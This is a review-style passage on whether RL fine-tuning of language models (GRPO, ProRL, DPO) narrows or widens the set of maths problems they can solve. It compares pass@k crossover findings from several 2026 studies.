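Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questions how often trained models fall behind their untrained versions. Of nine published models, only one did so by a statistically significant margin, and the result was no longer significant after correction for the nine tests. Length limits can also distort the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per solution, one untrained model reached the limit in 30.6% of attempts and its trained version in 12.2%, which made the untrained model look worse than it was.

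Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including ProRL's, fell behind their starting model between about 10 and 60 attempts. The two 7-billion-parameter models showed no detectable loss. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with four versions of GRPO. All four fell behind their starting model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, whereas SFT stayed ahead throughout.

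On average, training improved the hard problems. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the untrained model could solve but on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the untrained model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. The odds formula would predict the same result for both, because it treats every problem separately. In a real model, training on one problem changes the answers to others, and can leave the model unable to solve a problem it used to solve.

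Chen and colleagues argue that such losses hide real gains. They followed the problems that the untrained model failed 256 times in a row and found that some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others later stopped being solvable. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a problem with a 0.5% success rate fails 256 attempts in a row 28% of the time. Their second experiment, which is more convincing, updated the model only on problems with no right solution among eight samples, which lowers the probability of the wrong solutions. Pass@256 then rose above the untrained model's on difficult tests.

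Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the findings in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. When they trained a model on a mixture of easy and hard problems, it improved mostly on the easy ones. Hard problems did more to expand the range of problems it could solve, but long training on them made it forget easy ones. On unfamiliar tasks, a model has little to forget, so this expansion is visible in the results. In mathematics, which models have already practised heavily, forgetting can cancel out the expansion. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the two nearly balanced after GRPO, when a model could solve 5.4% of problems it previously couldn't but could no longer solve 6.3%.

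The dispute therefore concerns a fairly small share of mathematics problems, and most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy comes from better odds of solving problems the model could already solve sometimes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper does find a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training, along with a much larger improvement in formatting.

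DPO in rounds is probably less able to teach a model new abilities than these online methods. Chen and colleagues could train on problems with only wrong solutions. DPO can't use such problems unless someone supplies a correct solution or helps the model find one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a teacher's guidance on problems a model could barely solve or couldn't solve, followed by reinforcement learning, raised both pass@1 and pass@256. Nobody has run the corresponding test on the DPO models. The pass@n results for Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B cover far fewer attempts than the 200 or so at which Yang's GRPO models fell behind, so they can't show whether rounds of DPO cause similar losses.
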